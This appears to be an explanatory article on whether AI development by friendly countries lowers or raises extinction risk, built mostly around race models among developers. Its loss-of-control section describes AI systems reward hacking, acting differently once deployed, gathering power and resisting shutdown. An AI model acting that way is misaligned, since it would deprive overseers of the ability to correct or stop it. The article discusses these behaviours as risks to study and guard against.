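# Whether AI development by friendly countries lowers or raises the risk of human extinction

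## What is being compared, and how AI could cause extinction

AI governance is the field that studies how states and companies should manage artificial intelligence. One of its questions is whether AI development by friendly countries lowers or raises the risk of human extinction. Many researchers expect companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, and then superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. Many of them also think that such systems could kill everyone. If they are right, relations between the countries that build the systems could affect whether humanity survives.

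Here, countries are friendly if each would lose little from the other gaining the technology first. They are usually allies, but friendliness is a matter of degree. Britain would mind an American success much less than China would, and many countries fall in between.

The question can mean three different things:

- Is humanity safer if the states that build the most powerful AI are friends than if they are enemies?
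- If some states are already friends, is it safer for them to pool their work than to work apart?
- If a bloc of friends (a group that develops AI together or coordinates how it does so) faces a rival outside, is it safer for the bloc to race the rival or to reach terms with it?

Friendship between countries, a merger of their AI programmes and a race against a rival can affect the risk differently. Suppose the United States, Britain and Japan trust one another. Each has little reason to skip safety tests to beat the other two, so their friendship lowers the risk. If they then merge their programmes, they have one project to watch over instead of three, but it has more chips and staff and may reach superintelligence sooner. If they use the merged project to outrun China, they again have a reason to rush. Someone could sensibly favour the alliance but oppose the race, or favour the race but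 doubt that a merger would help to win it.

### What counts as extinction

Extinction is the death of all humans. It is narrower than existential catastrophe, which is any permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a permanent dystopian society as an example of an existential catastrophe that people would live through. A disaster could also kill most of the world's population without causing extinction, if enough people survived to start again.

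People who want democracies to build superintelligence first often fear that a dictatorship would use it to rule forever. That would be an existential catastrophe, but it could happen without anyone dying, so it matters here only to the extent that fear of it changes how much risk governments take.

### Three routes

Writers on the subject usually name three ways AI could lead to extinction: loss of control, war between major powers, and deliberate misuse.

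Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how this could happen. Developers train AI partly through rewards, which stand in for what they want. Capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward, and some current ones knowingly break rules to get it. A system that behaves well in training may do so for reasons its developers cannot see, and may behave differently in use. Since power and resources help with almost any goal, a system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather both and to prevent its own shutdown. It could kill people without being hostile to them, by using up what they need to live.

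Killing every human would be hard, even for an AI that tried. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) describes an investigation of whether an AI could succeed, by Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, with an engineer and a mathematician. Firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The team found two plausible methods. One was to release a combination of engineered pathogens, provided that something also reached the communities that would isolate themselves. The other was to secretly manufacture a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide. For either method, an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction,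 control over the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI that had taken control would not need to cause extinction quickly, because it could do so at any later time. This is a good reply because an AI beyond human control would probably already have most of the things on Vermeer's list. The exception is the aim of extinction, but on Rendall and colleagues' account, people could die as a side effect of some other aim. Vermeer's analysis is good evidence that an AI would struggle to kill everyone while people could still fight back, but it is much less reassuring about what would happen after that.

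War could begin because one state feared that another was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all others. Rendall and colleagues note that states with such fears have attacked in the past, before their rivals could gain the advantage. Governments might also hand launch decisions to machines to save time in a crisis. And because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, both sides might expect to win. But there are also reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in its development, an attack on data centres or computer networks might not stop a rival's programme, and China and the United States could each retaliate with nuclear weapons.

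If Vermeer's team is right about nuclear weapons, a war over AI would probably cause mass death but not extinction. It could still contribute to extinction if the fighting involved engineered pathogens, or if it left the survivors unable to cope with another threat, such as an out-of-control AI.

Misuse means that people use AI to kill on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world and released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill and equipment to create new pathogens, and argue that AI assistants could make that number many times larger. Their list of dangers also includes AI races and accidents inside organisations, but those are better thought of as conditions that make one of the three routes more likely.

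### How friendship could matter

Friendship between developers could change the risk through several channels, and most of them can work in either direction.

The best known is the pressure to cut safety work in an AI race, where developers gain by being first and can go faster by taking less care. A developer will give up more care the worse it would be to lose, and losing to a friend is less bad than losing to an enemy. Formal race models make this precise. A false belief that a race is on can have the same effect as a real race. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* (2023) compares this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials built up their arsenal to catch up with a Soviet Union that was in fact behind. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now racing to superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race could push it into one. Such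 mistakes should be rarer among friends, who can more easily look at each other's work, though they may also trust each other too readily and not look.

Relations between countries also affect how dangerous it is to delay superintelligence. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, distinguishes step risks, which come all at once with an event such as the creation of the first superintelligence, from state risks, such as nuclear war, which build up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend) lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On these figures, a year's delay reduces the total risk if all other risks together grow by less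 than one point in that year. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 points, but war between hostile powers could add much more. Waiting is therefore safer when countries are friendly than when they are hostile, even leaving aside the fear of losing a race. McAleese's numbers are very rough, but this reasoning would hold with others.

The number of developers matters because the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone. If ten independent laboratories each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a lethal system to be safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Friendly states reduce the number of separate judgements when they merge their programmes and increase it when they help one another start new ones.

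The spread of know-how also has mixed effects. If one country learns how to keep a superintelligence under control, everyone gains when the others learn it too. Even rivals have reason to share such methods, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Friendly countries would share more, and sooner. But engineers who exchange safety methods may also exchange ways of making AI more capable, and a powerful system could be stolen from any site that holds a copy, so each additional site adds risk.

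Finally, a bloc that combines its chips, money and talent looks more threatening to an outside rival than its members did separately, however friendly they are with each other. The rival may speed up its own AI development, spy more or, in the extreme case, attack. Much of the world's advanced chip production is in Taiwan, which China and the United States could fight over even without an AI race.

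### Adding up the risk

McAleese defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe over time. Restricted to extinction by way of AI, and divided up by developer, the same idea gives a simple accounting identity:

Total risk = sum over developers of (chance that it is first × chance that its AI causes extinction) + chance of extinction through war

In symbols, the risk of extinction is R = Σ pᵢqᵢ + w. Here pᵢ is the chance that developer i is the first to build superintelligence, qᵢ is the chance that its AI causes extinction if it is first, and w is the chance that war does so. The pᵢ can add up to less than one because nobody may ever build superintelligence. Extinction through misuse counts toward the qᵢ of the developer whose system the attackers use, even if they stole it. To avoid double counting, w excludes any extinction already counted under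 a developer. The formula is a simplification because it covers only the first superintelligence, and a later one could escape control too.

Suppose that every developer's AI is equally dangerous, so each qᵢ equals q. The sum becomes q times the chance that anybody builds superintelligence, and it makes no difference who does. A builder's nationality does not by itself make a misaligned system safe or dangerous. If an AI in California pursues an unintended goal and takes the resources people need, Californians die along with everyone else. Good intentions help against misuse, because a well-meaning government will not order a massacre, but not against loss of control, where the system no longer does what its builders want. Nationality can matter indirectly, if developers in one country take more care, have more time or guard their systems better. Anyone who claims that a friendly winner is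 safer has to show such a difference.

The terms also depend on one another, and arguments about AI races often go wrong by changing one and holding the rest fixed. In an invented example, a friendly bloc has a 70 percent chance of being first, and its AI would have a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. An outside rival has the other 30 percent, and its AI would have a 20 percent chance of causing extinction because the rival is less careful. War adds 1 percentage point, so the total risk is 7 + 6 + 1 = 14 percent. If the bloc speeds up until its chance of being first is 90 percent and nothing else changes, the total falls to 9 + 2 + 1 = 12 percent, and racing appears to lower the risk. But suppose the hurry raises the danger of the bloc's own AI from 10 to 13 percent, and the rival's alarm doubles the risk from war. The total is then 11.7 + 2 + 2 = 15.7 percent, higher than the original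 14. Even if the risk from war stayed the same, speeding up would raise the total risk if the danger of the bloc's own AI passed about 12 percent.

### Who is at the front in December 2026

American companies lead in AI development. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI into one index. In its data, which run to about the end of 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that two American models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top of the index in November 2026.

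Chinese companies are some months behind. Epoch AI put the average gap at seven months, with a range from four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's average and the other two estimates are all well under a year, though they cover somewhat different sets of models. Gul adds that Chinese capability is spread over dozens of fiercely competing companies, so an agreement with China would have to bind many developers.

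Most allies of the United States have no frontier AI developer. Google's AI laboratory is based in London, but its owner is American. No two friendly states today both build the most capable AI, so nobody can directly observe how two such states would behave. Pooling would mostly mean that allies contributed money, chips or staff to an effort led by American companies. Those companies also race each other, and friendship between governments does not stop them. In 2026, the United States and its friends can already choose whether to try to stay ahead of China or come to terms with it.

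## A simple race model: enmity and the number of developers

Developers have less reason to cut corners on safety when losing a race would do them little harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this idea, which can be used to calculate how much friendliness helps and how that depends on the number of developers. A journal version followed in 2016, and several later models of AI races extend this one.

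In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. A team could be a company, a country or a bloc. The race works like this:

- Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. It is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
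- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own level of safety.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and there is no disaster, 1 − e if another team wins and there is no disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Enmity, written e, is how bad it is for one team if another wins. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that at e = 0.4 a rival's success is 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

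Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that enmity depends on how much the technology is worth as well as on hostility. Even bitter rivals would not take great risks to be first with a slightly better fighter jet, because the loser would be only slightly worse off. The three also presume that the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But even friendly countries might care a good deal about losing to each other if the technology were superintelligence.

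The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with caution. If μ is 10, a team that gives up all its precautions gains one point in a contest where capabilities differ by up to ten. If μ is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up a tenth of its safety. Armstrong and colleagues do not estimate μ for AI. The percentages below are calculated from their formulas with μ = 1, unless another value or source is given. They are useful for comparing kinds of race but are not forecasts.

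Armstrong and colleagues solve the model by finding an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, not even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Since all n teams are in the same position, they choose the same level of safety, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

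Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its score rises by ε, so it now wins the races it would have lost by less than ε. Its own capability is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width μ, so the chance of such a narrow loss is ε/μ. Winning one of these races is worth s to the team, and letting the rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected benefit of lowering safety is therefore ε × se/μ.

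The cost comes from the races that the team would have won anyway. They make up 1/n of the total, and each now carries an extra chance ε of disaster, so the expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the benefit and the cost are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, the teams choose full safety and there is no disaster. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

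With two teams, the risk is 50 percent if they are complete enemies (e = 1) and zero if e is 0.5. With five teams, it is 80 percent at e = 1 and still 60 percent at e = 0.5. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win. A team that expects to lose most of the time is unlikely to be harmed by its own recklessness, but it still gains as much as before from a small cut in safety.

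The formula depends on enmity (e) and the number of developers (n) only through their product, e × n. Five fairly friendly developers with an enmity of 0.4 pose the same risk as two complete enemies, whose enmity is 1, because both products equal 2. If friendly countries helped one another start new frontier programmes and the number of developers doubled, enmity would have to halve to keep the risk the same.

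The size of the effect depends heavily on μ. At μ = 2, even two complete enemies would choose full safety, so making them friendlier would not lower the risk.

### When each team knows only its own capability

Developers usually know something about how capable they are, and the more capable ones take more care over safety. A strong team expects to win without taking risks, so it has more to lose from a disaster it causes, while a weak team has little chance of winning unless it takes risks.

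A team with capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. That is also the chance that a cut in safety does harm without changing who wins. The benefit of the cut depends on how closely the scores are packed. If safety rises by s′ for each extra unit of capability, scores rise by only 1 − s′, so a gain of ε in score is enough to overtake rivals who are up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable. Setting the benefit equal to the cost and cancelling common factors leaves

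se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), which gives s = x/(en − e + 1)

with a maximum of 1. For two teams this is simply s = x/(1 + e).

Friendship reduces the risk of disaster much less here. With two teams, the risk is 67 percent at e = 1 and 56 percent at e = 0.5. It falls towards 33 percent as e approaches 0, when the teams hardly mind who wins.

This happens because the teams' scores bunch together when enmity (e) is low. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, which for two teams equals x × e/(1 + e), where x is the team's capability. At e = 1 the scores range from 0 to 0.5, but at e = 0.01 they all lie between 0 and about 0.01. A team of middling capability could then raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent by lowering its safety by just 0.001. Winning is worth very little to the team, but it also gives up very little safety to improve its chance.

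The bunching starts with the weakest teams. A team that almost never wins loses almost nothing by dropping its precautions, so even a weak preference for winning will lead it to drop them. Slightly stronger teams must then reduce their own precautions a little to stay ahead of it, which puts the same pressure on the teams above them.

This result assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a better score makes a state more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. Two states then return to full safety as enmity approaches 0, because a weak state can win by chance and suffer from its own carelessness, and a tiny cut in safety no longer greatly improves the odds of winning. Since luck plays some part in real research, very close friends would probably do better than the 33 percent result, though they have to be friendlier when there is less luck.

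### When everyone knows who is ahead

If all capabilities are public, what matters is the gap, Δ, between the leader and its closest rival. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The rival can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the rival. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The rival stays behind as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

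The leader takes as much care as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e.

For example, suppose the leader's capability is 0.8 and its rival's is 0.6, a gap of 0.2. If they are complete enemies (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If e is 0.5, the risk is 60 percent. The risk disappears only when e is 0.2 or less. If the gap were smaller, enmity would have to be even lower to eliminate the risk.

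The risk at μ = 1, averaged over all possible gaps between two teams, is e − e²/3. It falls from 67 percent at e = 1 to 42 percent at e = 0.5, and approaches zero as enmity does.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | near 0 | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
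| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 | near 0 | 0% | 17% | 0% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk depends only on e × n. This is still approximately true when teams have information about capabilities. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 then face a risk of 60 to 68 percent, compared with 67 percent for two complete enemies.

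### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. A team in that position cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race, and doing so might spoil a victory it would have had anyway. When teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones know they have to gamble. When they also know each other's, two closely matched teams know that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

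When capability matters a great deal, the risk is highest if information is public. For two complete enemies with μ = 10, the risk is zero if they know nothing, about 1 percent if each knows only its own capability, and about 10 percent if everything is public. With private information, a disaster is likely only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ², whereas with public information a disaster is likely whenever their capabilities are close, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ.

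Between friends, though, openness about each other's capabilities can be safer than partial secrecy. At μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams face a 42 percent risk if everything is public and 56 percent if each knows only its own strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is also safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins. Their parameter m measures how reliably a better performance wins the race. In a simulated race with an enmity of 0.9, public information was more dangerous only when m was above about 6, a level at which a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. Below that level, it was safer for both states to know where they stood, since a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble.

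They illustrate both effects with Cold War examples. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States could see that it was narrowly behind, and it hurried a satellite into orbit within four months. Their example of the danger of secrecy is the "missile gap" of the same years, when the Soviet Union exaggerated its strength without proving it. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it and are too few to test it.

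The case for keeping capabilities secret is also weaker in models where developers make repeated choices. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), for instance, firms that receive less timely information about each other develop the technology to a more dangerous point.

### What happens when teams merge

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 60 percent with five teams to 50 percent with four, 33 percent with three and zero with two. If all the teams merge, there is no race, and the remaining team has no reason to choose less than full safety.

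Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar conclusion about the number of developers with a different model, in which companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Total risk rises with the number of companies in all of Gan's calibrated cases. Companies could also end the contest without merging if they all published their findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Friendly countries could try the same, although Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

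One reason a merger might not help is that having more teams can be safer if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams but only about 1 percent with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be a weak one that has taken risks.

The formulas also leave out the fact that merged teams become stronger. They draw every team's capability from the same range, however many teams have gone into it. Suppose three complete enemies have publicly known capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The leader is 0.4 ahead, so the risk is 60 percent. If the two laggards merge and together reach 0.8, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent, even though there are now fewer teams. If the leader instead absorbs its closest rival, the gap to the remaining team grows to at least 0.5 and the risk falls to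 50 percent or less. Proposals for joint projects among allies therefore need to be judged partly on which teams would merge.

### What could lower enmity

Armstrong and colleagues write that "friendly teams make friendly AIs." They suggest building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. But countries can also lower enmity in the model's sense without coming to like each other.

One way to lower enmity is to share the prize. Bova and colleagues analyse a windfall clause, a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose two complete enemies each promise that, if they win, half of the prize will go to causes that both value to some extent, so that giving the whole prize to those causes would be 40 percent as bad as a disaster. By Bova and colleagues' formula, this lowers the effective enmity from 1 to 0.625. With no information about capabilities, the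 risk then drops from 50 to 20 percent. But a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise. Enemies need such a clause more than friends do, but friends could probably use it more easily because they would have more reason to believe each other.

Fear of disaster has the same effect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses separate numbers for the winner's advantage, W, and the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured against the value of winning safely. Converted to Armstrong and colleagues' scale, these give an enmity of W/(1 + C). If the winner takes everything (W = 1) but a disaster is nine times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 9), enmity is only 0.1. Two such rivals with public information would face a risk of about 10 percent, compared with 67 percent at an enmity of 1. Hostile governments that truly fear extinction would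 therefore act much like friends. In Roussel and colleagues' own model, where states can only race or pause, a smaller winner's advantage also makes it easier for both to pause. States in that model are most likely to race when they are nearly level.

### How far to trust the model

The model assumes that enmity is the same between every pair of teams, and this is the assumption that matters most for friendly countries. Suppose two allies face one enemy. An ally that cuts corners may only overtake its friend, which gains it little, whereas the enemy gains a lot by overtaking either ally. The enemy therefore has more reason to take risks. The three would choose different levels of safety and have different chances of winning, so the formulas above would no longer hold, even with an average value for enmity. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmities as a possible refinement but do not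 solve that case. Their model is good evidence that a race among friends is safer than a race among enemies, but it cannot settle whether a friendly bloc should race an outside rival.

The teams in the model also fear a disaster equally. Emery-Xu and colleagues let this vary, assuming that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. They find that a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting by cutting corners too. A country whose companies race each other, as American companies do, has more than one team.

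In the model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk, but a losing developer can also cause a disaster, either during the race or by carrying on after it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser's precautions matter. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. Suppose both states' precautions count equally, luck plays no part, and the states have no information about capabilities. Under their formula, the risk for two complete enemies is then 75 percent instead of 50, and for two states with an enmity of 0.5 it is 25 percent instead of zero. States choose full safety only if their enmity is 0.4 or lower.

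The model also understates the risk at full safety. A team that chooses s = 1 faces no risk, as if everyone knew how to make powerful AI safe and only had to take the time. If the best available precautions still left a 10 percent chance of disaster, friendly teams could not get below 10 percent, however little they minded losing, because friendship removes only the risk that comes from haste.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Few governments would say they prefer extinction to a rival's success, but some people might accept a high risk of death to avoid permanent rule by an enemy. A team with an enmity above 1 could gain by sabotaging its rival's safety work or by starting a war, but the model includes neither option.

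Finally, each team in the model chooses its level of safety once, all at the same time. Real developers can watch each other, slow down after a frightening accident, or offer to take more care if their rivals do the same. This could make even a race between enemies less dangerous than the formulas imply, if each side can tell whether the other has really slowed down.

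## Models in which states wait, catch up or slow down together

In later race models, states can hold a system back until they understand it better, react when a rival catches up, or slow down if the rival does too. Friendlier states generally run less risk in these models, but friendship could also raise the risk in some ways.

### Waiting until the technology is safer

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper, model two states that compete for a decisive strategic advantage. The race works like this:

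- Each state has a level of technical knowledge, from 1 to 3. In each period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. Both states know where both of them stand.
- In each period, a state can wait or deploy the technology. It can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better.
- A more capable version is more likely to win the race. But the closer a version is to the limit of what the state knows, the more likely it is to cause a disaster for both states.
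- An attempt may also fail harmlessly, in which case the race goes on.
- A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without any risk.
- The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e. If there is a disaster, both get −1.

Here e is enmity, on the same scale as before.

Waiting to deploy makes the technology safer but gives the rival time to win. A state that fears its rival will be reckless may also deploy early, because a quick victory ends the race before the rival can cause a disaster.

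Most features of the race can raise or lower the risk, depending on the others. Enmity is the exception. Stafford and colleagues find that more of it either raises the risk of disaster or makes no difference. In their example, Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might accept more risk to have the weapon first.

One of their examples shows how large the effect might be. The leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and each has a 25 percent chance of moving up in any period. The leader's older version has a 45 percent chance of winning and a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster if deployed. Its newest version has a 95 percent chance of producing either victory or disaster. The laggard has only one version, which is as dangerous as the leader's newest but less likely to win. The table gives the total chance that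 the race ends in disaster, calculated from the model with these settings. Where several equilibria exist, it uses the safest, as Stafford and colleagues do.

| Chance that deploying the newest version causes a disaster | Total risk at e = 0.2 | Total risk at e = 0.3 | Total risk at e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 11% | 11% |
| 16% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| 18% | 0% | 9% | 19% |
| 25% | 0% | 4% | 27% |
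| 35% | 0% | 4% | 8% |

Suppose the newest version has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster. At an enmity of 0.6, both states immediately deploy the most capable version they have, and the total risk is 27 percent. At 0.3, both wait, and they deploy the older version only if the lagging state catches up. At 0.2, both wait until one of them has mastered the technology, and there is no disaster.

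As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the zeros depend on the assumption that a state can make the technology perfectly safe by taking enough time.

### How safer technology can raise the risk

The column for an enmity of 0.3 also shows what Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation, which means taking more risk because each risky act has become safer. When the newest version has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster, neither state is willing to deploy it, and the total risk is 4 percent. Once engineers reduce that chance below about 20 percent, the states would deploy the newest version if they drew level, and the total risk rises to 9 percent. Below about 17 percent, the laggard also stops waiting, the leader deploys its newest version immediately, and the total risk rises to 17 percent.

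From that point, further safety improvements lower the total risk, because both states are already as reckless as they can be, but the improvements have to be large. Even if the newest version had only a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the lowest the example allows, the total risk would be about 5 percent, still slightly higher than when the technology was too dangerous to use.

More hostile states reach this point sooner. At an enmity of 0.6, the total risk peaks when the newest version has about a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, and any safety improvement below that level lowers the total risk. A small advance in safety is therefore more likely to help very hostile states, which would have deployed the dangerous version anyway, than states that are on fairly good terms and might have waited.

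Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold safety results until they can reduce the danger substantially. Researchers could also work on making a weaker version safer, so that states have a reason to choose it over the most powerful one. In their example, major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous robots for fear of terrible mistakes, and modest safety improvements might persuade them to go ahead while much of the danger remains.

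In every row of the table, lower enmity goes with an equal or lower total risk, so this result is not a reason to prefer enemies. But it means that friendly countries should not assume that shared safety research will make them safer if it also leads them to deploy sooner. The problem would be worse if they misjudged the danger. States respond to the risk they believe they are taking, so a method that only made an AI system look safe would make them bolder without protecting them.

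### A capable and hostile laggard

In the previous section's model, the danger is greatest when two closely matched rivals know each other's capabilities. Stafford and colleagues find, however, that a close race can be safer than a clear lead if the state that is behind is both hostile and capable. While it is behind, that state can compete only by deploying AI it barely understands. If it catches up, it can deploy equally capable AI that it understands better.

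The laggard takes this gamble only if it dreads losing and has a reasonable chance of winning with its existing technology. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who is close enough behind to win by cutting a corner. A runner who is too far behind gives up, and so does a state with very weak technology, however hostile it is. If the states are only moderately hostile, the laggard waits, and the total risk is usually lower with a clear leader than with a tie.

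The difference can be large. Suppose a state has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster if it deploys the best version it can build, but only a 1 percent chance with the version one level below. An attempt ends the race 14 percent of the time with the basic version and 25 percent of the time with the newest. The chance of moving up a level is 1 percent in each period. Under the model's rules, two complete rivals with an enmity of 0.9 face a total risk of about 7 percent if they are level and 41 percent if one is ahead. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard waits, and the risk is about 7 percent in both cases.

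Chinese companies are less than a year behind American ones. Whether China is a capable laggard in this sense depends on two things that are hard to judge: whether a system some months behind could still win a decisive advantage, and how much China's leaders would fear an American victory.

The result also matters for countries choosing whom to help. Strengthening the leader might put the laggard so far behind that it gives up, or it might leave the laggard desperate but still able to gamble. Helping the laggard catch up could make it more careful, or it could make a hopeless competitor dangerous. Stafford and colleagues warn against drawing simple advice from this. They think it may be more effective to reduce enmity or to give both sides incentives not to deploy the riskiest technology.

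### Slowing down together

In Stafford and colleagues' model, states can wait but cannot control how fast they learn. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two developers choose their speed. They ask when the developers would choose pacing, which means advancing AI capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up. Several heads of AI companies have called for pacing.

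Each developer can choose any speed from 0, a complete pause, to 1, the fastest possible. Safety advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only when the leading system's capabilities are ahead of safety, and it would permanently end both developers' profits. In the simplest version, the chance of a disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, is then a constant, λ₀.

A developer's own progress at full speed raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's lowers it at rate β. If both race, each developer's profit grows at α − β, which is positive because α is larger than β. If both pace, their profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but there is no risk.

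Whether pacing is worthwhile depends on how much the developers value the future. If they discount it at rate r, a profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate x is worth 1/(r − x) in total. The hazard has the same effect as extra discounting, because any future profit may never arrive. Starting from a tie at the edge of safety, the two options are therefore worth:

- joint pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- joint racing: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ₀)

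Joint pacing is at least as good when the hazard is at least as large as the growth that both give up by slowing down (λ₀ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)).

A high enough hazard can make it worthwhile for a developer to slow down even if its rival never does. Suppose the leader is exactly level with safety while its rival races to catch up. If the leader slows to speed g until the rival catches up, it loses growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard in the meantime. The leader loses β from the rival's progress either way. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile if λ₀ is greater than (1 − g)α.

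Fudenberg and Koh use these two cutoffs to separate three cases:

- **Only racing:** if λ₀ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the developers cannot sustain joint pacing.
- **Racing or pacing:** if λ₀ is between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria. Developers that expect each other to race will race, and developers that expect each other to pace will pace.
- **Only pacing:** if λ₀ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

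They call the strategies in these equilibria racing and pacing. A developer that follows the pacing strategy still races if capabilities are already far beyond what safety work can handle, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

In the middle case, both developers would usually prefer to pace together, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. They can sustain it if each threatens to race forever if the other stops pacing. This works only if both dislike the prospect of a race.

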